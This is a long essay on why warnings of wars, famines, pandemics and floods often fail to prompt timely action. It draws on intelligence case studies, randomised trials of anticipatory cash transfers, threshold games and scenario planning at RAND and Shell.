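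On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy in Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, received a similar message but thought the main danger was sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. He told Washington about his measures against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him. No one had settled in advance what a commander should do on receiving such a warning.

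On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, a radar crew detected the incoming planes about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell, but an inexperienced officer took them for American bombers due from California. A last warning from Washington went by commercial telegraph and reached General Short hours after the attack. Faster delivery might not have helped much. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites Wohlstetter's view that by that morning it may have been too late for effective military action.

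### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies build up their forces for weeks, and explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Under that theory, nearly every new sign had an innocent explanation. One sign that didn't fit was that the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left both countries on 4 and 5 October.

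Early on 6 October, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on word from an Egyptian source that the attack would come that day at sunset. It came at 2 p.m. Israel's leaders had about ten hours' warning, but their defence plans relied on reservists and assumed at least 48 hours' notice to call them up. The evidence became good enough to convince everyone only when too little time remained to call up the reserves as planned.

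Ikani notes that ministers were reluctant to mobilise earlier because it would harm the economy and might prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war themselves. Israel had also made expensive preparations that spring for an attack that did not come. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said then that war was unlikely, so the false alarm strengthened his reputation before he was proved wrong in October.

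American analysts also misjudged the situation in 1973. Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes an official post-mortem that called their assessment "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Grabo lists 1973 among the crises in which analysts had plenty of indications and too many people would not believe them.

### Somalia, 2011

The Somali famine of 2011 followed eleven months of accurate warnings. Two monitoring bodies, one funded by the United States and the other run by the United Nations, tracked rainfall, food prices and malnutrition. They began warning of a crisis in August 2010, and in March 2011 they said that famine was possible if the next rains failed. The UN declared a famine on 20 July. Christopher Hillbruner and Grainne Moloney (2012), who worked on these systems, describe the warnings in *When Early Warning Is Not Enough*.

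Large sums of aid arrived only after the declaration. Many people had died by then, because the UN declares a famine only when malnutrition and death rates have passed set limits, such as two deaths a day for every 10,000 people. A donor who waits for a declaration is using a lagging indicator as a trigger. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) estimated that the crisis caused 258,000 more deaths than normal, about half of them among children under five.

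Donors had reasons to hesitate. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had expelled many aid agencies. US counter-terrorism law exposed agencies to prosecution if their supplies reached the group. But the US government eased those rules within weeks of the famine declaration, and agencies found ways to send cash through local traders, so at least some obstacles could have been removed sooner. Rob Bailey (2012) argues in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* that officials also risk more blame for wasting aid than for sending it late. Some agencies now arrange the money in advance so they can release it on the basis of a forecast.

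### British pandemic planning before COVID-19

British officials had warned of a pandemic for years. In July 2018 they told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of one was about 3 per cent a year, and that in a reasonable worst case influenza would kill 750,000 people. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is about one in four. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

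The UK's 2019 national risk assessment contained two main scenarios for human infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic killed up to 820,000 people, and in the other, an outbreak of a new disease killed 200. Planners based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never became a pandemic. The expert committee advising them had called such an outbreak likely but declined to estimate its probability or impact more closely. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, more than a thousand times the figure in the second scenario.

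The choice of scenario determined what Britain prepared. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed that the disease would spread, so they concentrated on coping with illness and death and gave little thought to stopping transmission. Britain therefore had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly. The plans also did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). The risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one for the Covid-19 inquiry, and the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, doubts that it ever existed.

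Twelve weeks passed between the first reports from Wuhan at the end of December 2019 and Britain's lockdown on 23 March 2020. That was too little time to build a national testing system from a small base, but Britain had been warned of a pandemic in general terms more than a decade earlier. Even its influenza preparations had known gaps. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal, found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By 2019 the follow-up work was two years behind, and according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, planning for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further.

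Hallett's verdict benefits from hindsight, since experts across the Western world had also ranked influenza first. She agrees that influenza is still the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to let one scenario stand for all pandemics. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to swine flu, had seen that danger in 2010, when she expressed unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Hallett recommends planning for a range of scenarios.

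### Ukraine, 2022

In autumn 2021 the United States began telling its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and it later published much of its evidence. In late January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border, a step that an exercise does not explain. Allied governments had had months of warning when Russia invaded on 24 February.

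The French and German governments remained unconvinced that Russia would invade Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by a difficult overland journey. Ikani traces much of the doubt to earlier American errors, above all the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war and the failure to foresee how fast Kabul would fall in 2021. French analysts also correctly judged that conquering Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses, but wrongly inferred that Russia would not try.

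Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the danger in public, partly because panic would damage the economy. Israeli ministers had weighed a similar cost in 1973. Governments still acted on the warning. Britain and the United States sent anti-tank weapons before the invasion, and Ukraine moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes. Many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

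Ikani uses such cases to argue for grading three parts of a warning separately, rather than calling the whole a success or a failure: whether analysts understood the threat, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were willing to consider it. When Russian hackers entered the Democratic National Committee's computers in 2015, US agencies identified them correctly. An FBI agent then phoned the committee's switchboard, which put him through to the help desk, and the committee did not cooperate fully until nine months later. Ikani rates the analysis a full success and the communication a significant failure. The grades are her own judgement, but reformers can use them to see which part failed, since better intelligence would not have helped the Somalis and faster communication would not have changed Britain's pandemic plan.

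### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reform could end such failures. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it through what they already believe. They need those beliefs, because nobody could make sense of thousands of reports without some theory of what the other side wants. In 1973, Israel misread the evidence because it relied on a theory that had served it well until then.

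Betts also held that each remedy creates a new problem. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues soon treat the objections as routine. Bringing in more agencies produces more opinions, and a leader can pick the most convenient. Reform may reduce failures, but governments should also prepare to withstand a surprise. Grabo, who is nearly as pessimistic, observes that the inquiry after each failure recommends much the same changes as the last one did.

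Erik Dahl (2013) argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* that scholars had studied too many failures and too few successes. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and also examined terrorist plots that the authorities had stopped. He found that general warnings were common before both successes and failures, but that in the successes leaders also received precise warning of a particular attack and were willing to act on it.

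Before the Battle of Midway, U.S. Navy codebreakers in Hawaii worked out the target, the approximate date and much of the Japanese plan. Some officers in Washington doubted that Midway was the target. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to report a shortage of fresh water in a message that Japan could read, then intercepted a Japanese report that "AF", the code name for the target, was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted their work and placed his carriers in ambush, where they sank four Japanese carriers.

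Midway was an easier case in one respect, because the United States and Japan were already at war. Grabo notes that people who readily infer an attack from a military build-up in wartime resist the same inference in peacetime. Dahl's finding suggests where to focus effort, and it is compatible with Betts, who never denied that warnings sometimes succeed. The finding is most useful where the response is quick, such as moving a fleet or arresting a suspect. Precise warning tends to come late, as it did in Israel. Anyone who needs 48 hours to mobilise an army, or years to build a testing system, must either start responding on the general warning that Dahl found insufficient or find a way to respond faster.

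### Hindsight and missing cases

Knowing how events turned out makes the outcome look more predictable. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, those who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent.

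Grabo found that even people who had worked on a crisis later believed they had seen it more clearly than they had. Post-mortems can also present facts as if analysts had them at the time, even though the reports arrived weeks later. An investigator therefore needs to know when each report arrived as well as when the event it describes happened. Wohlstetter's great advantage was that she included the noise, meaning the other material officials were reading in the same weeks.

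Even careful study of the documents can't recover cases that nobody wrote up. Researchers have closely studied the build-up to the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but few people remember the prolonged fear soon afterwards that the Soviet Union would invade Romania, which it never did. Leaving out cases like Romania creates the same bias as studying only the lakes that collapsed. Ikani adds that successes attract less attention and often stay secret. Computers can't easily make up for the missing cases either. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, partly because there are so few past crises to learn from.

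Successful warnings can look like false alarms, as when a central bank prevents a recession. Donors responded much earlier to a severe drought in Somalia in 2016–17, and no famine followed, probably in part because of the early aid. An aggressor may also call off an attack because its target gave in or mobilized its army. Some evidence suggests that Egypt considered attacking in the spring of 1973 and postponed it. If so, the Israelis who prepared for war that spring were less mistaken than they seemed in October.

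Agencies can at least keep records of warnings of events that did not happen. Grabo urged agencies to keep their files on old crises even if nobody had asked for the files in years. Hardly anyone wanted the studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt until the summer of 1968, when Soviet troops were waiting on the Czechoslovak border.

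## Controlled trials of acting before a disaster

In Somalia in 2011, donors released most of their money only after the famine declaration. Aid agencies have since tried schemes, mostly for floods, in which they agree in advance to pay when a forecast passes a set level. Researchers have tested some of these schemes by randomly choosing which villages get their money early. The trials provide fairly good evidence that fast help benefits people more than slow help, but much less evidence about the value of the forecasts.

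### Setting a trigger in Uganda

*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 88 per cent of humanitarian money arrives only after a disaster has begun to do harm. Under the scheme it proposes, an agency decides beforehand which forecast will release money, what the money will buy and who will act. The agency writes these decisions into standing instructions and keeps the money in a preparedness fund, so that nobody has to debate the forecast on the day it arrives.

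The Uganda Red Cross tried acting before floods in Teso, a swampy region in the north-east where floods cut roads, destroy crops and spread disease. The German Red Cross provided a fund of 100,000 euros. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team chose the trigger for action.

The researchers first had to define a flood, because the area had only one river gauge and nobody knew how much water it took to cause damage. They took river flows from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a worldwide computer model, and compared them with disaster records and newspaper reports from 2009 to 2014. They set the danger level at the 95th percentile. Flows in this top 5 per cent occurred in 2010, 2011 and 2012, when people had reported floods, but not in 2013 or 2014, when nobody had. A cut-off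 below the 93rd percentile would have counted years without a disaster, and one above the 99th would have missed most of the flood years.

Residents, officials and disaster managers then discussed what the Red Cross could usefully do before a flood. They settled on three actions.

| Action | Days needed | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets** | 4 | 30 days |
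| **Dig drainage trenches around homes** | 4 | 90 days |
| **Bag food and move it to high ground** | 7 | 30 days |

The forecast must look at least as far ahead as the number of days needed to carry out an action. That number is this small only because the Red Cross buys supplies and trains volunteers at the start of the flood season. The action's useful life affects how the team scores the forecast. If the flood comes five days later than predicted, a forecaster may count a false alarm, but the Red Cross counts a hit because the family still has its chlorine tablets. The Red Cross also doesn't repeat an action until the last one's useful life has ended.

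The disaster managers next estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. About a quarter would not accept even one needless evacuation, so the team dropped evacuation from the list. For the three actions in the table, they agreed on about five times in ten. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that people often say "50 per cent" when they are unsure, so the figure may not reflect a considered preference.

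The last step was to find a forecast that met this limit. GloFAS produces 51 slightly different forecasts a day, and the share of them above the danger level gives the probability of a flood. The team compared these probabilities with the gauge readings for 2,014 days and calculated

false alarm ratio = actions in vain / all actions

The real record covered only five and a half years and contained few floods, so the researchers also created 10,000 alternative records by drawing 60-day blocks from it at random. With the trigger set at a 30 per cent chance of flooding, 24 per cent of these records had a false alarm ratio above one half. That share fell to 19 per cent with the trigger at 50 per cent, and to 18 per cent with the trigger at 70 per cent. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues considered this good enough to start, and argued that an agency with a duty to help people could not wait years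 for better data. But because the method only rearranges floods already in the record, it can't show how well the forecast would predict a kind of flood that the river did not have in those years.

In November 2015 a forecast for Uganda reached the trigger, and the Red Cross handed out purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags. One of the project areas then reported flooding. *Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015) calls this the first time the International Red Cross had acted before a disaster on a scientific forecast of flood risk. In a looser sense it had done so in 2008, when its West African office bought relief supplies ahead of the rains because of a seasonal forecast. When floods came, the supplies were available in about 2 days instead of 40. The Ugandan result is encouraging, but the project tolerated five false alarms in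 every ten activations, and it would take many more activations to check whether the actual rate stays within that limit.

### What a false alarm costs

Under the cost-loss rule, a needless precaution costs the same as a useful one. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost, ΔC, for acting in vain. It covers things like returning supplies to the warehouse and the damage to the agency's reputation. If R is the share of actions that a disaster follows, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting prevents, their condition for acting simplifies to

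R × L > C + (1 − R) × ΔC

Suppose acting costs 10 and prevents a loss of 40 if a flood follows. If false alarms carry no extra cost, the agency should act when at least a quarter of its actions will be followed by a flood. If each false alarm costs a further 10, that share rises to 40 per cent. The Ugandan managers rejected evacuation because the extra cost of a false alarm (ΔC) is high.

In a pilot of heavy-rain alerts in England and Wales, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, or 25 per cent, in the areas studied. Emergency responders wanted greater certainty, saying that below 70 per cent they could do little more than raise awareness. Although 86 per cent of recipients called the alerts useful, only 59 per cent took any action after receiving an advisory.

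### Early and late cash in Nepal and Bangladesh

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had arranged to help 12,500 households in Nepal's Karnali river basin if it flooded in 2022. WFP's *Impact of Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2025) describes a trial within that operation. Researchers from WFP and the World Bank randomly divided 140 villages, with 2,983 eligible households, into two groups. One group was to receive cash as soon as possible after the trigger, and the other at the usual time, one to two months after the flood. Two villages later dropped out because of insecurity. Each household received 15,000 rupees (about $115), enough to cover 80 per cent of a month's basic food needs.

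*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) combines this trial with a second one, in Bangladesh in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 300 villages there to three groups of 100, and WFP sent each household 5,000 taka ($41) by mobile phone. The third group received the money last, so for a time it served as a comparison group with no aid. The first round of interviews covered 2,212 households in Nepal and 4,721 in Bangladesh.

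Both countries used two triggers. In Nepal, the UN's emergency fund released preparatory money when the seven-day forecast gave a 70 per cent chance of a flow that the river reaches about once in two years. Payments to households required an alert from the national weather service and either a similar three-day forecast or a river height above the government's set level. These conditions were met on 8 October 2022. The river peaked the next day, but the first payments to the "anticipatory" group went out on 11 October, two days after the peak, and only half the group had the cash within six days. In Bangladesh, the early payments began two days before the peak. Christian and colleagues give two dates for the trigger there, 18 June and 4 July, so it is unclear how long after the trigger the payments began.

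The first survey took place after the early group received its cash but before anyone else did. The table gives the difference between the early group and the group next in line, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors. Higher numbers are better in the first and last rows and worse in the other two.

| Outcome | Nepal | Bangladesh | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food consumption score** | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.9) | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.3) |
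| **Coping index (skipping meals, borrowing food)** | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) | −1.3 (−2.4 to −0.2) | −1.1 (−1.9 to −0.4) |
| **Anxiety and depression, in standard deviations** | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.04) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.01) | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |
| **Life satisfaction, in standard deviations** | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.32) | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.32) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) |

The gains were modest. The combined gain in the food consumption score was 2.4 per cent of the average score of about 47, and its interval just includes zero. The main change was that families ate meat on about one more day a month. In Nepal, the share of households with an acceptable diet rose by 8 percentage points, from 74 per cent. In Bangladesh, where the payment was much smaller, households paid early also borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more.

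At that stage the trial compared people who had cash with people who did not, so a difference is unsurprising. The second survey is a better test of timing because it took place after the late group had received its money. If early payment only brings the benefit forward, the late group should be doing better by then. In both countries, however, the two groups had similar food scores and mental health. Christian and colleagues conclude that the early group benefited at first and was no worse off later.

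This argument is stronger for Bangladesh than for Nepal. In Nepal, the researchers interviewed early households about a month after their first payments and late households about six weeks after theirs, so they could have missed a short-lived gain in the late group. In Bangladesh, the interval was about two weeks for both groups, and the third group was still waiting. The early group's food score was 2.2 points higher than the waiting group's. The late group's was 1.1 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the early and late groups could also be due to chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that late cash did nothing.

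By the final survey, three to eight months after the flood peak, the researchers found no lasting effect on food consumption, mental health, borrowing, savings, assets, migration or planting. In Bangladesh, the early group did score 0.9 points better on the coping index than the group paid a month after the flood, but it did no better than the group that waited two months, so early payment is an unlikely explanation. In Nepal, WFP found benefits for farming only among the hardest-hit households. With so many outcomes and subgroups, a few such results would appear even if early cash had no lasting effect.

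### Nigeria and the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran a similar trial in north-east Nigeria in 2022, with money from Google.org. Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues evaluated it in *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (2023). Farming households received one large payment, either before the floods or after the peak. According to IRC, households paid early relied less on harmful ways of coping, took more precautions against the weather and invested more in productive assets. IRC's summary does not include the size of these effects.

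A long flood season and difficulties in reaching the area delayed the late payment in Nigeria by about two months, to early November, according to IRC's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. The final survey took place in early to mid-December, little more than a month after the late group received its money. Some of the difference in investment might have disappeared by the spring. The delay was realistic, though, since late aid often arrives later than planned.

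The most striking results come from an earlier study in Bangladesh. In July 2020, WFP sent $53 to about 23,000 households roughly a week before the local flood peak. In the major floods of 2017 and 2019, help had arrived about 100 days after the peak. *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response*, by Pople, Hill and colleagues, draws on interviews with nearly 9,000 households. Those that received the cash were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, 12 per cent more likely to evacuate and 17 per cent more likely to move their livestock to safety. Three months later, most of the effects were small.

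Pople and colleagues do not report assigning the money at random. They compared households that received it with households that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who are easy to reach by mobile phone may also find it easier to evacuate. They also compared early cash with no cash, so the effects they measured combine the value of the money with the value of having it early.

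| Study | Early group | Comparison group | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nepal 2022** | $115, from two days after the peak | The same, about six weeks after the peak | Yes |
| **Bangladesh 2024** | $41, from two days before the peak | The same, one or two months after the peak | Yes |
| **Nigeria 2022** | One large payment before the floods | Cash after the peak, in early November | Yes |
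| **Bangladesh 2020** | $53, about a week before the peak | No payment | None described |

### Whether the forecast was worth having

In the Nepal and Bangladesh trials, both groups received the same flood warnings, WFP had chosen the recipients before the flood, and the forecast proved correct. The trials therefore measure the benefit of paying people quickly after a correct alarm. In Nepal, an agency that had registered households in advance and simply watched the river might have paid them just as fast.

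Researchers could measure what the forecast adds by randomly paying some households a few days before the flood peak and others a few days after it. The closest evidence so far is from 2020, when Pople and colleagues found that receiving the cash one day earlier slightly improved people's welfare. A forecast should matter most for things people can do only before the water arrives, such as moving cattle. People can still buy food afterwards if the shops are open.

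A full test would also have to cover false alarms by following households that received money when no flood came. Even a correct forecast for a river can be wrong for a particular house. Water entered the homes of 47 per cent of the surveyed households in Nepal and 39 per cent in Bangladesh, though many others lost crops or fell ill. An agency that pays after a flood can check who suffered. Christian and colleagues leave such errors to future research.

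A payment made on a false alarm still goes to a poor family, but it leaves less money for flooded families. Suppose a fund can make 1,000 payments. If it pays after floods, all 1,000 can go to flooded households. If it pays on forecasts and half of them are false alarms, only 500 will. Suppose also that cash is worth half as much to a family that escaped the flood as a late payment is to a flooded family. Early payments to flooded families must then be worth more than one and a half times as much as late ones to justify acting on the forecast. None of the trials estimated either value, and WFP says a proper comparison of cost and benefit will require much more detailed spending records.

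Balana and colleagues set a similar condition, concluding that anticipatory cash makes households more resilient provided that good data exist to predict a high probability of a shock. For the many places without such data, the safest lesson from the trials is to register people and arrange the money before the flood season, since that speeds up payment whatever triggers it.

### When a whole group has to act

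An aid agency can send cash on its own authority, but avoiding a climate tipping point would require many governments to pay, and each would prefer the others to pay more. Researchers study this problem with laboratory games in which a group must raise enough money to avoid crossing a threshold.

In the version used in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026), five players each start with 40 tokens worth 50 pence apiece. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 tokens into a common account. Players keep their remaining tokens if the group's total reaches the threshold by the end, and lose 90 per cent of them if it doesn't. Before the first and sixth rounds, players propose a group target and make non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

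If everyone knows that the threshold is exactly 100, each player can give 20 tokens and keep 20. A player who secretly gives 18 brings the total down to 98 and ends up with 2.2 tokens instead of 20, so no one gains by giving less. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, a total of 100 gives the group an even chance of reaching it, and each player ends up with 11 tokens on average. A player who gives 18 lowers the group's chance from 50 to 48 per cent but raises their own average to 11.7 tokens, while the other four together lose 1.4 tokens on average. With an uncertain threshold, each player gains by giving a little less, and if all of them do so, the group is likely to fail.

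In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes for groups to cross it. Groups often avoided crossing the threshold when the range of its possible locations was narrower than a certain width, but almost always crossed it when the range was wider. Halving the uncertainty may therefore change nothing if the remaining range is still too wide.

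In an earlier experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups better information halfway through the game. A warning that cut the range by 70 per cent had no effect, but one that cut it by 90 per cent sharply raised contributions and more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster. These warnings confirmed the expected position of the threshold. The 2026 experiment tested a warning that the threshold was nearer than people had thought, which in this game means the group must raise more money.

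The researchers recruited 750 people online and randomly placed them in 150 groups, 25 for each of six versions of the game. In two versions, the threshold began between 50 and 150 tokens, and players learned after five rounds that it had moved to around 150.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 100** | 100% | Not relevant |
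| **50 to 150** | 80% | Not relevant |
| **Exactly 150** | Nearly all | 64% |
| **100 to 200** | Nearly all | 28% |
| **50 to 150, then a warning of 135 to 165** | At least 90% | 28% |
| **50 to 150, then a warning of 145 to 155** | 100% | 36% |

Contributions rose sharply after both warnings. The warned groups became more likely to reach the original target of 100 tokens, although the evidence is borderline even with the more precise warning. They were not significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced an uncertain threshold of 100 to 200 from the start. With 25 groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

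The rules left the warned groups little time to catch up. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had raised 50 by halfway, an even pace for a target of 100, could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round. Knowing about the higher threshold earlier would have helped, but it would not have been enough for every group, since over a third of those that knew from the beginning that they needed exactly 150 still failed to raise it. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that governments would also need rewards, penalties or some concern for their reputation.

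Uncertainty about the lower threshold reduced contributions less than the researchers had expected from earlier studies. Groups facing a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100, and far more than purely selfish players would have given. Hurlstone and colleagues think uncertainty had less effect because their range was narrower than in earlier games of this type.

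Pledges and proposals made before the first round were poor predictors of what a group eventually gave, but those made before the sixth round were generally good ones. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore recommend requiring countries to submit new pledges after a serious climate warning.

Random assignment makes it fairly clear what caused the differences in the game, but the results may not carry over to governments. The players had equal resources, stood to win at most £20, and had no reason to doubt the warning. Governments that received a warning about the Atlantic circulation would differ widely in wealth and exposure, and they would first have to decide which scientists to believe.

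## Long-range plans in use: scenarios, signposts and adaptive pathways

The Uganda Red Cross needed a week's notice to move food to high ground, but a government that needs thirty years to replace a flood barrier has to start long before anyone can forecast the flood, and usually before experts agree on how likely it is. Planners have developed several methods for such decisions, all of which use a range of possible futures instead of a single best forecast.

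### Scenarios at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn's scenarios at RAND were step-by-step accounts of how, say, a crisis in Europe might turn into a nuclear war. He did not offer them as predictions. An officer who works through such a story has to notice each point at which somebody could have decided differently, which a probability alone would not reveal. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener applied the technique to whole societies, comparing a "surprise-free" projection with several variations. (Forecasters have since written similar scenarios for advanced AI.)

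Pierre Wack, a French planner at Shell, described the company's early scenarios in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. The first attempt, in 1971, combined high and low values of the obvious uncertainties. Managers could do little with the result, since they already knew that the price of oil might go up or down.

Wack's team then looked for developments that were already under way. He compared this to watching the Ganges, where heavy monsoon rain in the upper basin is sure to bring high water downstream several days later. In the oil market, demand was growing fast and American production had peaked. Some exporters with small populations would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers some scenarios in which the oil price rose sharply and others in which the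 existing order continued. For the existing order to continue, several miracles would have to happen at once, such as the discovery of vast new oilfields.

### Did the scenarios prepare Shell for 1973?

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and by January the posted price of Saudi crude had risen from about $3 a barrel to $11.65. A year earlier, Shell's planners had described the pressure behind the rise. They had expected prices to jump around 1975, when a price agreement with the exporters was due to expire, and did not foresee that a war would bring the rise forward.

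Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario team, gave the strongest version of the story in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). In his version, Shell was the only major oil company whose managers were emotionally prepared, and it rose from among the weaker majors to become one of the two largest. But Shell was already the second largest, after Exxon. Wack himself claimed less, estimating that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, while the others found them interesting but carried on as before.

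Shell also made expensive mistakes in those years. In 1971 its French subsidiary ordered two of the largest tankers ever built, and it took delivery of the first in 1976, when the world had far too many tankers. That order came before the 1972 scenarios, but in 1973 Shell entered a partnership with Gulf Oil in nuclear reactors that lost a great deal of money. Keetie Sluyterman covers this venture in her 2007 history of the company. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson argues that Shell used the scenarios to influence how others saw the future of oil as well as to anticipate it.

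Shell's planners understood the oil market unusually well in 1972, which probably helped the company's managers grasp the oil crisis that followed faster. There is much less evidence that Shell's decisions were better than its rivals'. Most of the favourable accounts come from people who worked on the scenarios, and we can't tell from one company's experience of one crisis what would have happened without them.

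### Do scenarios change decisions?

Experiments show that scenarios can change what people believe. Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked management students to estimate ranges for uncertain quantities. The ranges generally became wider after the students worked with scenarios, which is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario exercises made students less likely to be swayed by how a problem was worded. Neither study could follow real decisions to their outcomes years later.

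A vivid scenario can also mislead. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. One group gave it about 0.14 per cent. Another group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, gave 0.47 per cent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first, but the added detail made it easier to believe. A detailed scenario written to make managers take a danger seriously may also lead them to overestimate its likelihood.

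René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) assessed how well European companies were preparing for the future in 2008, then looked at their results seven years later. The best-prepared companies were 33 per cent more profitable than the average. But well-managed companies may both prepare better and earn more, so we can't conclude from the study that preparation caused the difference.

### Assumption-Based Planning

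Scenario writers must choose which of many possible futures to describe. RAND researchers found a more systematic way to choose while helping the US Army with a planning exercise that looked up to thirty years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan and ask what would have to go wrong for it to fail. Their main example is the Army's draft doctrine of September 1990, a plan for how it would fight about fifteen years later.

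The first step is to list the plan's important assumptions, those that would force the Army to change the plan if they failed. The team found 23 assumptions, eight of which the doctrine's writers had left unstated. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective.

The second step is to find the assumptions that could plausibly fail within the planning period. The team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had woken from a thirty-year sleep and had to work out what the Army should look like. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions, which showed what they thought might have changed. One expert asked whether projectile weapons were still the main force on the battlefield. The team chose four vulnerable assumptions to study further.

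Planners then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each vulnerable assumption. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference using the example of a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. The table adds a possible hedge for the Army and a signpost for the car.

| | Purpose | The Army's long-range weapons | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
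| **Signpost** | Show that the assumption is weakening | Another country demonstrates a defence against stealth | The engine starts to stall |
| **Shaping action** | Keep the assumption true | Research into ways round such defences | Repair the car |
| **Hedging action** | Prepare for its failure | Train some units to fight without the weapons | Ask a neighbour to lend theirs |

Technical signposts like the one in the table also give a rough lead time, because defence officials know roughly how long a weapon takes to go from demonstration to use. Political signposts are harder to interpret. The team imagined a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's police force, but no single event would clearly show that this had happened.

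An organisation doesn't have the resources to take every shaping and hedging action at once, so Dewar and colleagues ask two questions about each. Will there be a warning that the assumption is failing, and will it leave enough time to complete the action? The action can wait if both answers are yes. If there will be no warning, it can wait only if the organisation could still complete it quickly enough after the assumption had failed. All other actions need a decision now. These questions compare lead time with response time separately for each action in the plan.

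Shell faced a similar decision over a multibillion-dollar platform for Norway's Troll gas field. The platform would pay only if gas stayed expensive, and gas was expensive partly because European countries informally limited Soviet supplies. According to Schwartz, whose account Dewar and colleagues retell, Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West. They named Mikhail Gorbachev among the possible reformers whose rise would be a signpost. Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. As with the 1973 story, the account comes from an insider, and it doesn't show how many of Shell's other signposts proved useless.

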